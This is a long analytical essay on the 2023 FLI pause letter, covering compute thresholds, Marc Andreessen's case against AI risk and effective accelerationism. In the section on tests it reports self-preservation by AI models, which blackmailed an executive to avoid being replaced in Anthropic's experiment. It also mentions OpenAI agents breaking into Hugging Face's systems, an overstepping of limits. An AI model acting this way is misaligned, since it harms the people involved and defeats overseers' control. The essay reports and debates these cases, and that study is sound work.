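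Epoch AI's best estimate is that training GPT-4 took 21 trillion trillion operations, with a 90 per cent range from 8.2 to 44. These figures can serve as middle, low and high versions of FLI's threshold. FLI's pause would have run from 22 March to 22 September 2023. Developers rarely publish training dates, so the table lists models released during that period or in the months after it, with Epoch AI's estimates in trillions of trillions of operations.

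| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation | Over 8.2? | Over 21? | Over 44? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 7.3 | no | no | no |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 22 | yes | barely | no |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 10 | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 16 | yes | no | no |

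Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra clears all three. It was certainly in progress, because Pichai told Google's developer conference in May that Gemini was still in training (AIwire, 2023). GPT-4 Turbo is about as likely to clear them as not. Epoch AI inferred its figure from test scores, a method it found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 48. The model may not have involved a large new training run.

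The other two would count only under the low threshold, and perhaps not even then. Inflection trained its model on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, roughly what Meta achieved with the same type, the run took about two months. Inflection announced in late November that it had finished, so it probably started around the time the pause would have ended. Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus on data up to August 2023, so that run may have begun in the last weeks of the pause or after it.

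A pause at GPT-4's size would therefore have bound one developer for certain, probably no more than two, and at most four. This count includes only models that companies went on to release, and some companies may have put off larger runs for other reasons. Still, FLI was right that the pool of actors was very small.

The example also suggests a better reason than Pichai gave for doubting that the companies would have agreed. A rule that freezes everyone at the leader's level is hardest on whichever company is about to catch up. The pause would clearly have stopped only one training run, Google's. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 and said it was not training a successor, so it would have given up little.

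### Thresholds in law

Governments soon set thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act uses 10 trillion trillion operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI explains. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 100 trillion trillion operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in June 2023 that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". The threshold cannot have made it so, because governments can define one and developers can tell whether their models exceed it.

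However, setting a threshold too low does less harm if it triggers reporting than if it triggers a pause. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the European threshold has extra paperwork, whereas under FLI's threshold the same developer would have lost six months of work.

Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI's list has four models above the European threshold by the end of 2023 and 33 by mid-2025, with another 22 that it could not rule out. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found none above the American threshold. In February 2025, Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which was trained with more than four times that amount of compute. This is a serious problem for a permanent law but would hardly have mattered in a six-month pause.

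A harder problem is that training computation is an imperfect measure of ability. Inflection said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, reached 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 per cent of the computation. If so, a line at GPT-4's level would have let through a model nearly as good. Altman had warned of something like this in April 2023, when he said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023). If he meant that training would stop growing, he was wrong, since Grok-3 used about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4. But he was right that models would improve in other ways. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and its successors, gain much of their ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out. Epoch AI thinks that the small versions, such as o3-mini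 and o4-mini, probably fall below the European line.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a law requiring outside testing of every frontier model above a compute threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model. The threshold would be used only to select which models to examine, and the tests would measure what they can do. A small model that reasons well would still go untested if it fell below the threshold.

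## Marc Andreessen and the venture capitalists' case

Sundar Pichai liked the spirit of the pause letter but thought its request was unworkable. Marc Andreessen disliked both. He helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the software company Netscape. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in technology startups, many of which build AI. In June 2023 he argued that AI could not be dangerous in the way FLI feared, and in October he argued that slowing it down would kill people. The second argument depends on the first more than he admitted.

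Andreessen told Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery that he wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In the full conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he also named Brussels and other capitals. He said he could live with hysterical opinions but not with hysterical laws. The mood reminded him of the Covid pandemic, when he thought officials kept their rules long after the evidence had turned against them. He also felt that the technology industry owed the public an explanation of what it was building.

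### Whose intelligence?

Andreessen (2023) began *Why AI Will Save the World* with the benefits of AI. He argued that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from income and health to creativity and raising children, and that humanity used its intelligence to move beyond living in mud huts. Because AI can multiply intelligence, he reasoned, it can improve everything that intelligence improves. He imagined an "infinitely patient" tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist, and he called developing AI a moral obligation.

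The historical part is hard to dispute, though the literary scholar Alan Jacobs noted in his annotations to the essay that Andreessen's list of intelligence's achievements left out weapons. The bigger gap in the argument is the step from people to machines. The studies show that intelligence benefits whoever has it. Other people's intelligence helps us when they are on our side, and the letter's signatories doubted that AI would be. Thompson, who mostly agreed with Andreessen, raised this objection by imagining chimpanzees who had once seen no harm in smarter humans and now live in zoos. Andreessen replied that AI is a machine, not an animal, so his argument that AI would be beneficial already depended on his argument that it would not be dangerous.

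### Four smaller fears

Andreessen listed five common fears about AI: that it will kill us, ruin society, take our jobs, make inequality unbearable and help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four.

When Andreessen discussed whether AI would ruin society, he meant through hate speech and misinformation, and he argued from the battles over social media. He accepted that every country bans some speech, but said that once anyone has the power to restrict it, governments and activists will keep widening that power. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make its speech rules matter more than those of any social network. This is a serious worry that people can share whether or not they think AI is dangerous, but it has little to do with a pause in training.

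Andreessen accused pessimists about jobs of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Machines raise output per worker, so prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and firms hire workers to supply them. This describes the last two centuries fairly well. Andreessen applied it to a machine that can replace all human labour, and still predicted record wages. But if the machine can also do the new jobs more cheaply, firms have no reason to hire people for them. In October he turned to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others. The principle implies that people would always have something to sell, but it does not guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

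On inequality, Andreessen argued that the owners of AI will get richest by selling it to everyone, as carmakers and phone makers did. That is a good reason to expect wide access, but it leaves open who will earn an income, since people with free access to AI could still be out of work.

Andreessen accepted the fifth fear, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI, and he wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He opposed restricting the technology itself, arguing that AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by" and that only a world dictatorship could keep it from people. Anyone can download small models, but the systems FLI wanted to pause took tens of thousands of specialised chips to train. In the same month, Andreessen joked that a hostile AI would find Nvidia sold out, and told Stratechery about "a massive worldwide shortage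 of AI chips".

Andreessen thought a Chinese lead in AI was a greater danger than any of the five fears about AI he discussed, and he suspected that big companies were using those fears to win protection from competitors.

### "It's not alive"

Andreessen called the fear that AI would kill humanity "a profound category error". He told Thompson that evolution works through conflict and has left living things "wired for combat". AI, he argued, is a tool that people build from mathematics and code, and it "has what we design into it", so it has no drive to conquer anyone and will no more come alive than a toaster will. LeCun had made a similar point about the urge to dominate, but he assumed that machines would have objectives and trusted engineers to choose good ones, while Andreessen denied that AI had goals at all.

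A system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program gives up a pawn to protect its king, and a heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns, though neither feels anything. When AI safety researchers speak of what a system "wants", they mostly mean that it selects actions that lead to some result and tries others when those fail. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder published by another venture firm, Point Nine, said Andreessen's sentence would be a strong candidate for any prize for packing bad assumptions into few words.

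The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, also wrote a long reply, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Patel shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and his distrust of clumsy regulation, but complained that Andreessen had answered the fear of losing control of AI with aphorisms.

The phrase "what we design into it" also does not account for Bengio's point that engineers design how a modern AI learns, not how it behaves. Jacobs gave the example of chatbots that invented court judgments and insisted they were real, which nobody had designed them to do.

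Thompson raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Andreessen found it incoherent, saying that a machine clever enough to evade every human control would not be "so stupid" as to care only about paperclips. He was disputing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Thompson then asked whether Andreessen, who expected machines with enormous intelligence and no will, was relying on the same idea himself.

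Andreessen compared his opponents' theory to Marxist false consciousness but did not really answer it. Either possible answer would have weakened his case. If intelligence brings no motives, a highly intelligent machine could pursue whatever odd goal its training left it with, which makes the paperclip story possible. But if intelligence does bring sensible motives, a sufficiently intelligent machine will have its own aims, and his claim that AI wants nothing is false.

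Andreessen's one piece of evidence that a superintelligence would not be a moral idiot was that chatbots could already discuss moral dilemmas well. But a machine, like a person, can reason about right and wrong without acting on that reasoning.

### The cult

Much of Andreessen's essay is about the people who disagreed with him. He said AI risk had become a cult, and he adapted a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is near, to describe it. In his version, the believers expect an apocalypse, think only drastic action can prevent it, and see themselves as the devoted few.

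The resemblance to a cult is real in places, but a group can behave like a cult and still be right about a fact. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics without ties to AI companies. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These researchers could all be mistaken, but they are too numerous and too ordinary to be a cult.

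Andreessen also complained that the doomers, his word for people who think AI may destroy humanity, offered no testable hypothesis. This was a fair criticism in 2023, when most of their case consisted of thought experiments. When Thompson asked him for a test of his own view, he replied that current systems were not "declaring themselves emperor of earth", and that he would change his mind if one began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His examples were an AI that built its own chip factories and an AI that hired a hitman to kill him, but evidence of that kind would come too late to be much use.

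### Tests of what AI does

Researchers have since run earlier and cheaper tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In the inbox it found that an executive intended to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threatened replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost stopped. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37 per cent.

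The set-up was artificial. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The models may only have been imitating stories about rogue machines from their training data. Still, the experiment counts against Andreessen in two ways. The models acted to protect a goal and to avoid replacement without being alive. Some also wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and sent the blackmail message anyway, so their skill at moral argument did not restrain them.

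The Hugging Face break-in happened outside any simulation. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. LeCun's view that the agents had only followed instructions would also suit Andreessen, whose test requires that the AI "decided" to misbehave. But the test then depends on the machine's inner life, even though Hugging Face had intruders on its systems either way.

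### The manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, widened the argument from AI to technology in general. Techno-optimism is the view that technology and markets, if left free, solve most human problems. He argues that societies "grow or die" and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. Markets are the best way to produce it, he says, because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it.

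Andreessen cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen concluded that innovation is philanthropic by nature. The estimate is a good reason to think that markets produce too little innovation. But he did not mention that, by the same logic, a company that bears only a small part of the harm it causes will take too little care.

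Andreessen then said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. They included "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", along with socialism, monopoly and credentialed experts. He was especially angry about the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He argued that it had stifled nuclear power and so prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. This is his best historical example, because too much caution about reactors probably caused deaths. But the damage from a reactor failure is limited, as it is with LeCun's cars and jet engines, while the damage from an AI failure might not be.

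404 Media noted Andreessen's ties to effective accelerationism, whose abbreviation, e/acc, he had put in his Twitter name. He named two of the movement's anonymous leaders among his "patron saints". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also listened to him.

### The price of six months

Andreessen's most serious accusation in the manifesto is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that the preventable deaths that result are "a form of murder". He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could prevent, but gave no figures.

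Every number in the calculation is an assumption. Suppose that 60 million people die each year, that 8 billion are alive, and that an AI catastrophe would kill them all. Suppose too that a six-month pause delays every life-saving use of AI by six months, during which 30 million people die. If AI could prevent a share *s* of those deaths, the pause costs *s* × 30 million lives. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, and the pause removes a fraction *r* of that chance, it saves *p* × *r* × 8 billion lives on average. The pause breaks even when

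*p* = (*s* × 30 million) ÷ (*r* × 8 billion).

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even risk if the pause removes all of it | If it removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3 million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100% | 30 million | 0.4% | 4% | 38% |

Road accidents cause roughly 2 per cent of deaths, so ending all of them would fall between the first two rows. In the bottom row, AI prevents every death on Earth. Even then, less than 0.4 per cent of humanity would die because of the delay, so a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would save more lives than it lost, on expectation. The comparison stays the same if AI also ends ageing and each early death takes centuries of life from someone, because the victims of a catastrophe would lose those centuries too.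 Counting future generations would make every threshold far lower.

With Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century, the pause fails in all nine cells and looks indefensible. More than half of the surveyed researchers gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, and at 10 per cent the pause passes in eight. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if development continues at full speed. At that figure the pause passes in all nine. The last two figures include outcomes in which some people survive, so they somewhat overstate the case for the pause.

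The charge of killing therefore holds only if the danger is close to zero, and Andreessen thought it was because AI is not alive. He could have made the stronger argument that FLI never explained how six months would reduce the danger. If that reduction, *r*, is zero, no level of risk justifies the pause. Hoffman, who thought larger models were safer, would have put *r* below zero. An opponent who argues this way can agree with Christiano about the risk and still reject the 2023 letter.

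The assumption about *s* is also generous to Andreessen. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. FLI was not, since it wanted to hold back only models more powerful than GPT-4. The word "murder" does not hold up either, because it would equally apply to OpenAI, whose safety work delayed GPT-4 by over six months, and to medical regulators, who delay every new drug for trials.

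### The investors since

Andreessen's partner Martin Casado discussed the June essay with him on the firm's podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and Ben Horowitz, another partner, did the same for the manifesto. Steven Sinofsky, another investor, praised the manifesto, as did the heads of Shopify and Coinbase. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked "AI doomers" in similar terms. In August 2026 Sacks said that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. But Albert Wenger, another venture capitalist, criticised the June essay on Twitter, and Point Nine's writer quoted him with approval.

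In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It set out to oppose politicians who support policies that "stifle innovation". Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* listed the investor Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the PAC's other backers. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

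His opinions have changed little. In January 2026 a16z republished the manifesto podcast. In May he told Joe Rogan that people should see AI more as an aid to human thought than as a replacement for it, a view he set out in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026).

He has become more cautious, however, about how fast AI will change things. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because 8 billion people are slow to adapt. In June he told Navin Girishankar in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress were regulation, policy and infrastructure. If he is right, the manifesto overstated the harm of a pause in training, because a hospital that has yet to adopt last year's model loses little when the next one arrives six months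 late.

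## The effective accelerationists' case

One of Andreessen's two anonymous "patron saints" tweeted as "Beff Jezos", a pun on Jeff Bezos, until Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon. Verdon, a physicist, had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs AI hardware. The other, "bayeslord", stayed anonymous. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* set out the movement's doctrine in July 2022, eight months before FLI asked for a pause. Andreessen thought AI was safe because it was only a tool, whereas Verdon and bayeslord saw it as the next stage of a process that began with the first living cells, and wanted to speed up that process.

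### From heat to capitalism

The founders started from the physics of heat. Living things maintain and copy themselves using free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in food. They give off waste heat, which raises the entropy, or disorder, of their surroundings. The founders borrowed the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter in a flow of energy rearranges itself into forms that absorb and disperse that energy better. They concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

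They then argued that evolution is a special case of the same principle, because things that copy themselves disperse more energy. They describe intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, because an animal that recognises patterns can find food without waiting for its species to evolve. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. In the founders' view, capitalism moves resources to the units most useful to civilisation, so they call it "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to the philosopher Nick Land.

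The founders of effective accelerationism think that anyone who tries to run an adaptive system from above will fail. A planner sees only part of the system and has to use models simple enough for people to understand. Planners also prefer uniformity because it makes control easier, but uniformity removes the variety that lets the system adapt. The founders also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they do not mind whether intelligence runs on cells or chips. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and they think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach it.

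### What England's physics supports

England built on a well-tested result in physics. A microscopic process that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is *e*^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as the same process run backwards, where *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. England suggested that matter in a flow of energy might accumulate such changes until its form suited the energy that drove it.

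The exponential compares a process with its own reverse, but the founders use it to compare different possible futures of the universe. To do that, a physicist also has to know how easily matter can reach each future. Dry wood would release far more heat by burning than by sitting in a shed, but it can sit there for centuries if nobody lights it.

Verdon defended the idea at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He correctly pointed out that a person gives off more heat than a rock of the same mass, but a forest fire also gives off more heat than the animals in the forest. Life's advantage over a fire is that it lasts and finds new fuel, and England's work does not guarantee that any particular form of life will last.

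### Variety and Fisher's theorem

The founders base their argument about variety on a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher showed something narrower, that the rate of increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness means success in leaving offspring, and additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents reliably pass on.

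A dish holds 100 slow bacteria, which each leave one survivor in the next generation, and 100 fast ones, which each leave three. They copy themselves exactly, so their offspring inherit all the variation. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. When generations don't overlap, mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean, here 0.5. The next generation has 100 slow and 300 fast bacteria, with a mean fitness of 2.5. If every bacterium had left two survivors, the variance would have been zero and the mean would have stayed at 2.

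The next two gains shrink to 0.3 and about 0.13, because the fast strain is taking over and there is less variety left to select from. This supports part of the founders' case. Competition cannot improve a set of identical companies, and it uses up the variety it depends on, so somebody has to keep adding more. The arithmetic also applies to companies, provided they pass on whatever made them successful.

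Fisher's theorem does not support a general case against regulation, because a fit organism or company need not be good for anyone else. Suppose the fast bacteria owe their speed to a chemical that poisons the whole dish and halves every cell's survival in the next generation. Selection still raises the mean from 2 to 2.5, but the poison then cuts it to 1.25. The theorem remains true because Fisher counted only the change that selection causes, a qualification the founders left out. A rule against the chemical would reduce variety but leave the bacteria better off. AI companies that save money on safety at other people's expense pose the same problem.

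Variety also brings more bad outcomes, as Verdon admitted a few weeks before the pause letter, in a Twitter conversation with Andreessen transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. "There's more potential for downside, sure," he said, but there was more upside too. He wanted millions of people to experiment with AI models instead of 200 researchers in San Francisco. If each experimenter had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 0.02 per cent with 200 experimenters and 63 per cent with a million. Most experiments with small models carry no such risk, but FLI had not asked anyone to stop those.

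Verdon used Covid as his example. He said China imposed a single policy, while American states tried different ones and found a good compromise sooner, with less damage to the economy. He did not weigh the deaths, which exceeded a million in the United States. Even if his account is right, it favours fifty regulators over one but does not support removing regulators altogether.

### What a pause would break

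A pause goes against every part of the doctrine, though FLI's six months would have done so only mildly.

| What the founders believe | How a pause conflicts with it | What FLI's pause would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation should capture ever more energy | It holds back the technology they expect to help most | Delayed a climb that will take centuries |
| Capitalism finds the best use for resources | It stops investors from paying for larger models | Left them free to fund anything up to GPT-4's size |
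| Central control fails | It needs one rule for everybody and governments to enforce it | Bound at most four developers |
| Variety keeps a system adaptable | It puts the same ceiling over every laboratory | Given smaller developers time to catch up |
| Intelligence need not be biological | It protects human control against a possible successor | Postponed the question |

The first row refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Verdon wants humanity to climb it. He defines its first level as using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly 9,000 times the energy people use now. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, reaching that level would take about 460 years.

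A short pause might even have helped variety. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his priority was "a near equilibrium of capabilities", with openly available models not far behind the leading companies. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would have narrowed that gap. On central control, bayeslord had mocked the idea of steering civilisation over thousands or millions of years but conceded that planning for next week might be "okay", and a six-month pause is much closer to the second.

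The founders had better reason to fear what might come after the pause. In the same Twitter conversation, bayeslord called licences for training models or for holding large amounts of computing power "a massive risk", because so few companies make the chips that a regulator could easily control them. FLI did want governments to track large pools of computing power. Verdon later argued that no amount of control would satisfy people who put safety first, since they could always ask for a little more. LeCun made no such argument when he compared AI with the printing press. Verdon's argument is a prediction, and American policy has since loosened at least once, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule.

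### Safety without a pause

The founders do not oppose alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Verdon said that "if there was no one working on it", he would probably be "a proponent". He thought there was already too much pressure for caution, and described e/acc as an attempt to restore balance. He was also "for reliability engineering", but expected the market to do it better than regulators. He said companies should be liable for what their AI does, so customers would refuse to buy systems they could not trust.

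Fridman read Verdon four proposals by Bengio, Hinton and others. Verdon accepted liability and expected independent auditing firms to "naturally pop up", because customers would want proof of reliability. He rejected a fixed share of research spending for safety as arbitrary. He did not respond to the remaining proposal, that companies should have to take safety measures if they find dangerous abilities in a model. Elsewhere in the interview he wanted online platforms to certify which accounts belong to people and to label bots. Auditing, liability and ways to tell real from synthetic content are three of the seven items on FLI's list of permanent institutions, though Verdon differed from FLI over who should run them.

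Markets are good at showing whether a product works for its buyer, but worse at accounting for harm to other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not the customer of the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Liability helps only if the company can pay for the damage, and it doesn't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

A better safety argument came from bayeslord. He said that if companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society stays unprepared, and anyone who builds such a model for a bad purpose gains a large advantage. Wide release lets everybody adapt at about the same pace. This is a strong case for releasing moderately capable models early, but a weaker objection to a pause, which would also have given society time to adapt.

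Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, said in the same conversation that AI was "inherently uncontrollable", which delighted him. FLI had used nearly the same claim to justify the pause it proposed.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. A reader made this point in a comment under the founders' text, in which they had written of following "the will of the universe". The reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

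Verdon came closest to an answer when he compared the law to gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. But people don't need to be told to follow a law they can't disobey, and a six-month pause could not break it. He also said that the law was only statistical, so individual societies could go against it but would get "left behind". This turns the doctrine into practical advice to grow if you want to survive, as most people do. But that advice is only as good as the prediction behind it, and a society can also die from growing in a dangerous way.

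Verdon had another reason for choosing energy as the measure of progress. He called it an objective quantity with few ways to game it. Effective altruists count happiness, a measure he thought people could cheat by scrolling through TikTok forever. But a country could double its energy use by heating empty buildings without making anyone better off.

Verdon would not estimate the probability that AI kills everyone. He argued that the world is chaotic, so small errors in what we know grow exponentially, and nobody can forecast that far ahead. That is a fair criticism of precise figures. But if chaos rules out the doomers' forecasts, it also rules out the ones he made in the same interview, that physics made a "better and grander" future more likely and that tyranny through concentrated control of AI was much more probable than the disasters doomers describe.

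### Whether people have to survive

The founders' goal gives them a stronger reason for caution than FLI had. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Six months is one part in two billion of that, so a pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than that fraction. They can avoid this conclusion if they deny that a pause reduces the risk at all, or if they do not count the replacement of people by AI as a loss.

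The *Notes* leave the second way open. In them, Verdon and those who agree with him call themselves "post-humanists" and say that people will one day see loyalty to the human form as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that evolution could never have produced us if every earlier species had feared its successors. Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon basically agreed about what would happen and disagreed only about whether it would be terrible.

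Verdon sounded milder on the podcast. He thought the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside non-biological machines, though he granted that "we may dilute ourselves". He also spoke of a responsibility to the larger number of humans who could live in a richer civilisation. Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon replied that people choose which AIs to run, and so would make them useful and friendly, as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs.

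This is a good answer as long as people do the choosing. Dogs became friendly because humans controlled their food and breeding. An AI that earned its own money, or worked mainly for other AIs, would face a different kind of selection. Verdon also said that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If that configuration excludes people, his doctrine contains no reason to protect them. It would be unfair to say that Verdon wants humanity to die out, since he expects it to survive.

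His principles require consciousness to survive, so one short claim in the *Notes* matters a great deal. The founders say nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences, which act intelligently but experience nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. The best argument for this is that evolution gave us consciousness, so it was presumably useful. But evolution had only living cells to work with, and engineers might reach the same abilities by another route. Selection also acts on what a system does, so a zombie that behaved just like a conscious being would do equally well, and one that used less energy would do better. Today's AI systems write software and prove theorems, and nobody knows whether they are conscious. If they are not, then systems without consciousness already compete successfully with conscious ones at some tasks.

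If the founders are wrong about zombies, the successors they are willing to accept might spread across the galaxy and feel nothing. By the founders' own values, that would be a catastrophe and a reason to find out what we are building before we build more.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The physics has remained part of the movement's image. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quoted a boast from the Beff Jezos account that its side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon has said that he deliberately mixes jokes with serious claims because it is hard to argue with a cartoon. His political case is easier to take literally. The same interview discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American constitutional right to bear arms. The idea is that ordinary people need their own AI so that governments and large companies cannot dominate them.

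That comparison treats AI as powerful enough to be a weapon, whereas Andreessen has compared it to a toaster. Verdon and Andreessen are allies, but they have never agreed about what AI is. Verdon told Fridman that language models should have freedom of speech, and was willing to think of a neural network as alive while it runs. Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, discussed the thermodynamic roots of e/acc, but Andreessen still held that AI is best understood as code.

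In March 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argues for "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summed up Verdon's position as "progress is the only path forward", and Buterin's as a warning to accelerate carefully or risk losing control. They debated whether anyone can steer the development of AI, and how to stop a few people from controlling it. Both fear concentrated power and see open source as part of the remedy, so they disagree mainly about steering. Verdon's position on steering is harder to defend than in 2022, because he has long campaigned for open models and against licensing, and both are attempts to steer.

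The idea of a pause is still current. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a repost of the debate, lists another of the firm's episodes, "The Case Against an AI Pause". In July Verdon discussed the physics and the pause again in an interview for a documentary film, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which has a chapter called "Accelerate or Die".

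## Whether the letter made effective accelerationism grow

The dates only weakly support the idea that FLI's letter turned effective accelerationism from a private joke into a movement. Verdon and bayeslord had published their doctrine by July 2022, but few people outside one corner of Twitter heard of it until 2023. The letter appeared in between and asked for what the founders most feared. However, Andreessen was already talking to the founders in public before the letter came out, and the clearest surge in attention came nearly eight months after it, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

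### From a pun to a party

The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists had come to see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". According to Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024), Verdon's own announcement puzzled many readers, and Timnit Gebru called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

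The evidence of the movement's size is patchy, and most of it comes from journalists.

| Date | Events | Signs of e/acc's size |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2022 | Founding posts | Tweets with about 200 likes; audio rooms of 5 to 20 people |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A fringe of "bored tech workers" |
| 3 March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA model leaks | Andreessen joins the founders in a public conversation |
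| 14 to 29 March 2023 | GPT-4; the pause letter | No count |
| May to July 2023 | Extinction statement; Andreessen's first essay | "e/acc" in investors' Twitter profiles |
| October to early November 2023 | Andreessen's manifesto; Biden's executive order | Hundreds at a San Francisco nightclub |
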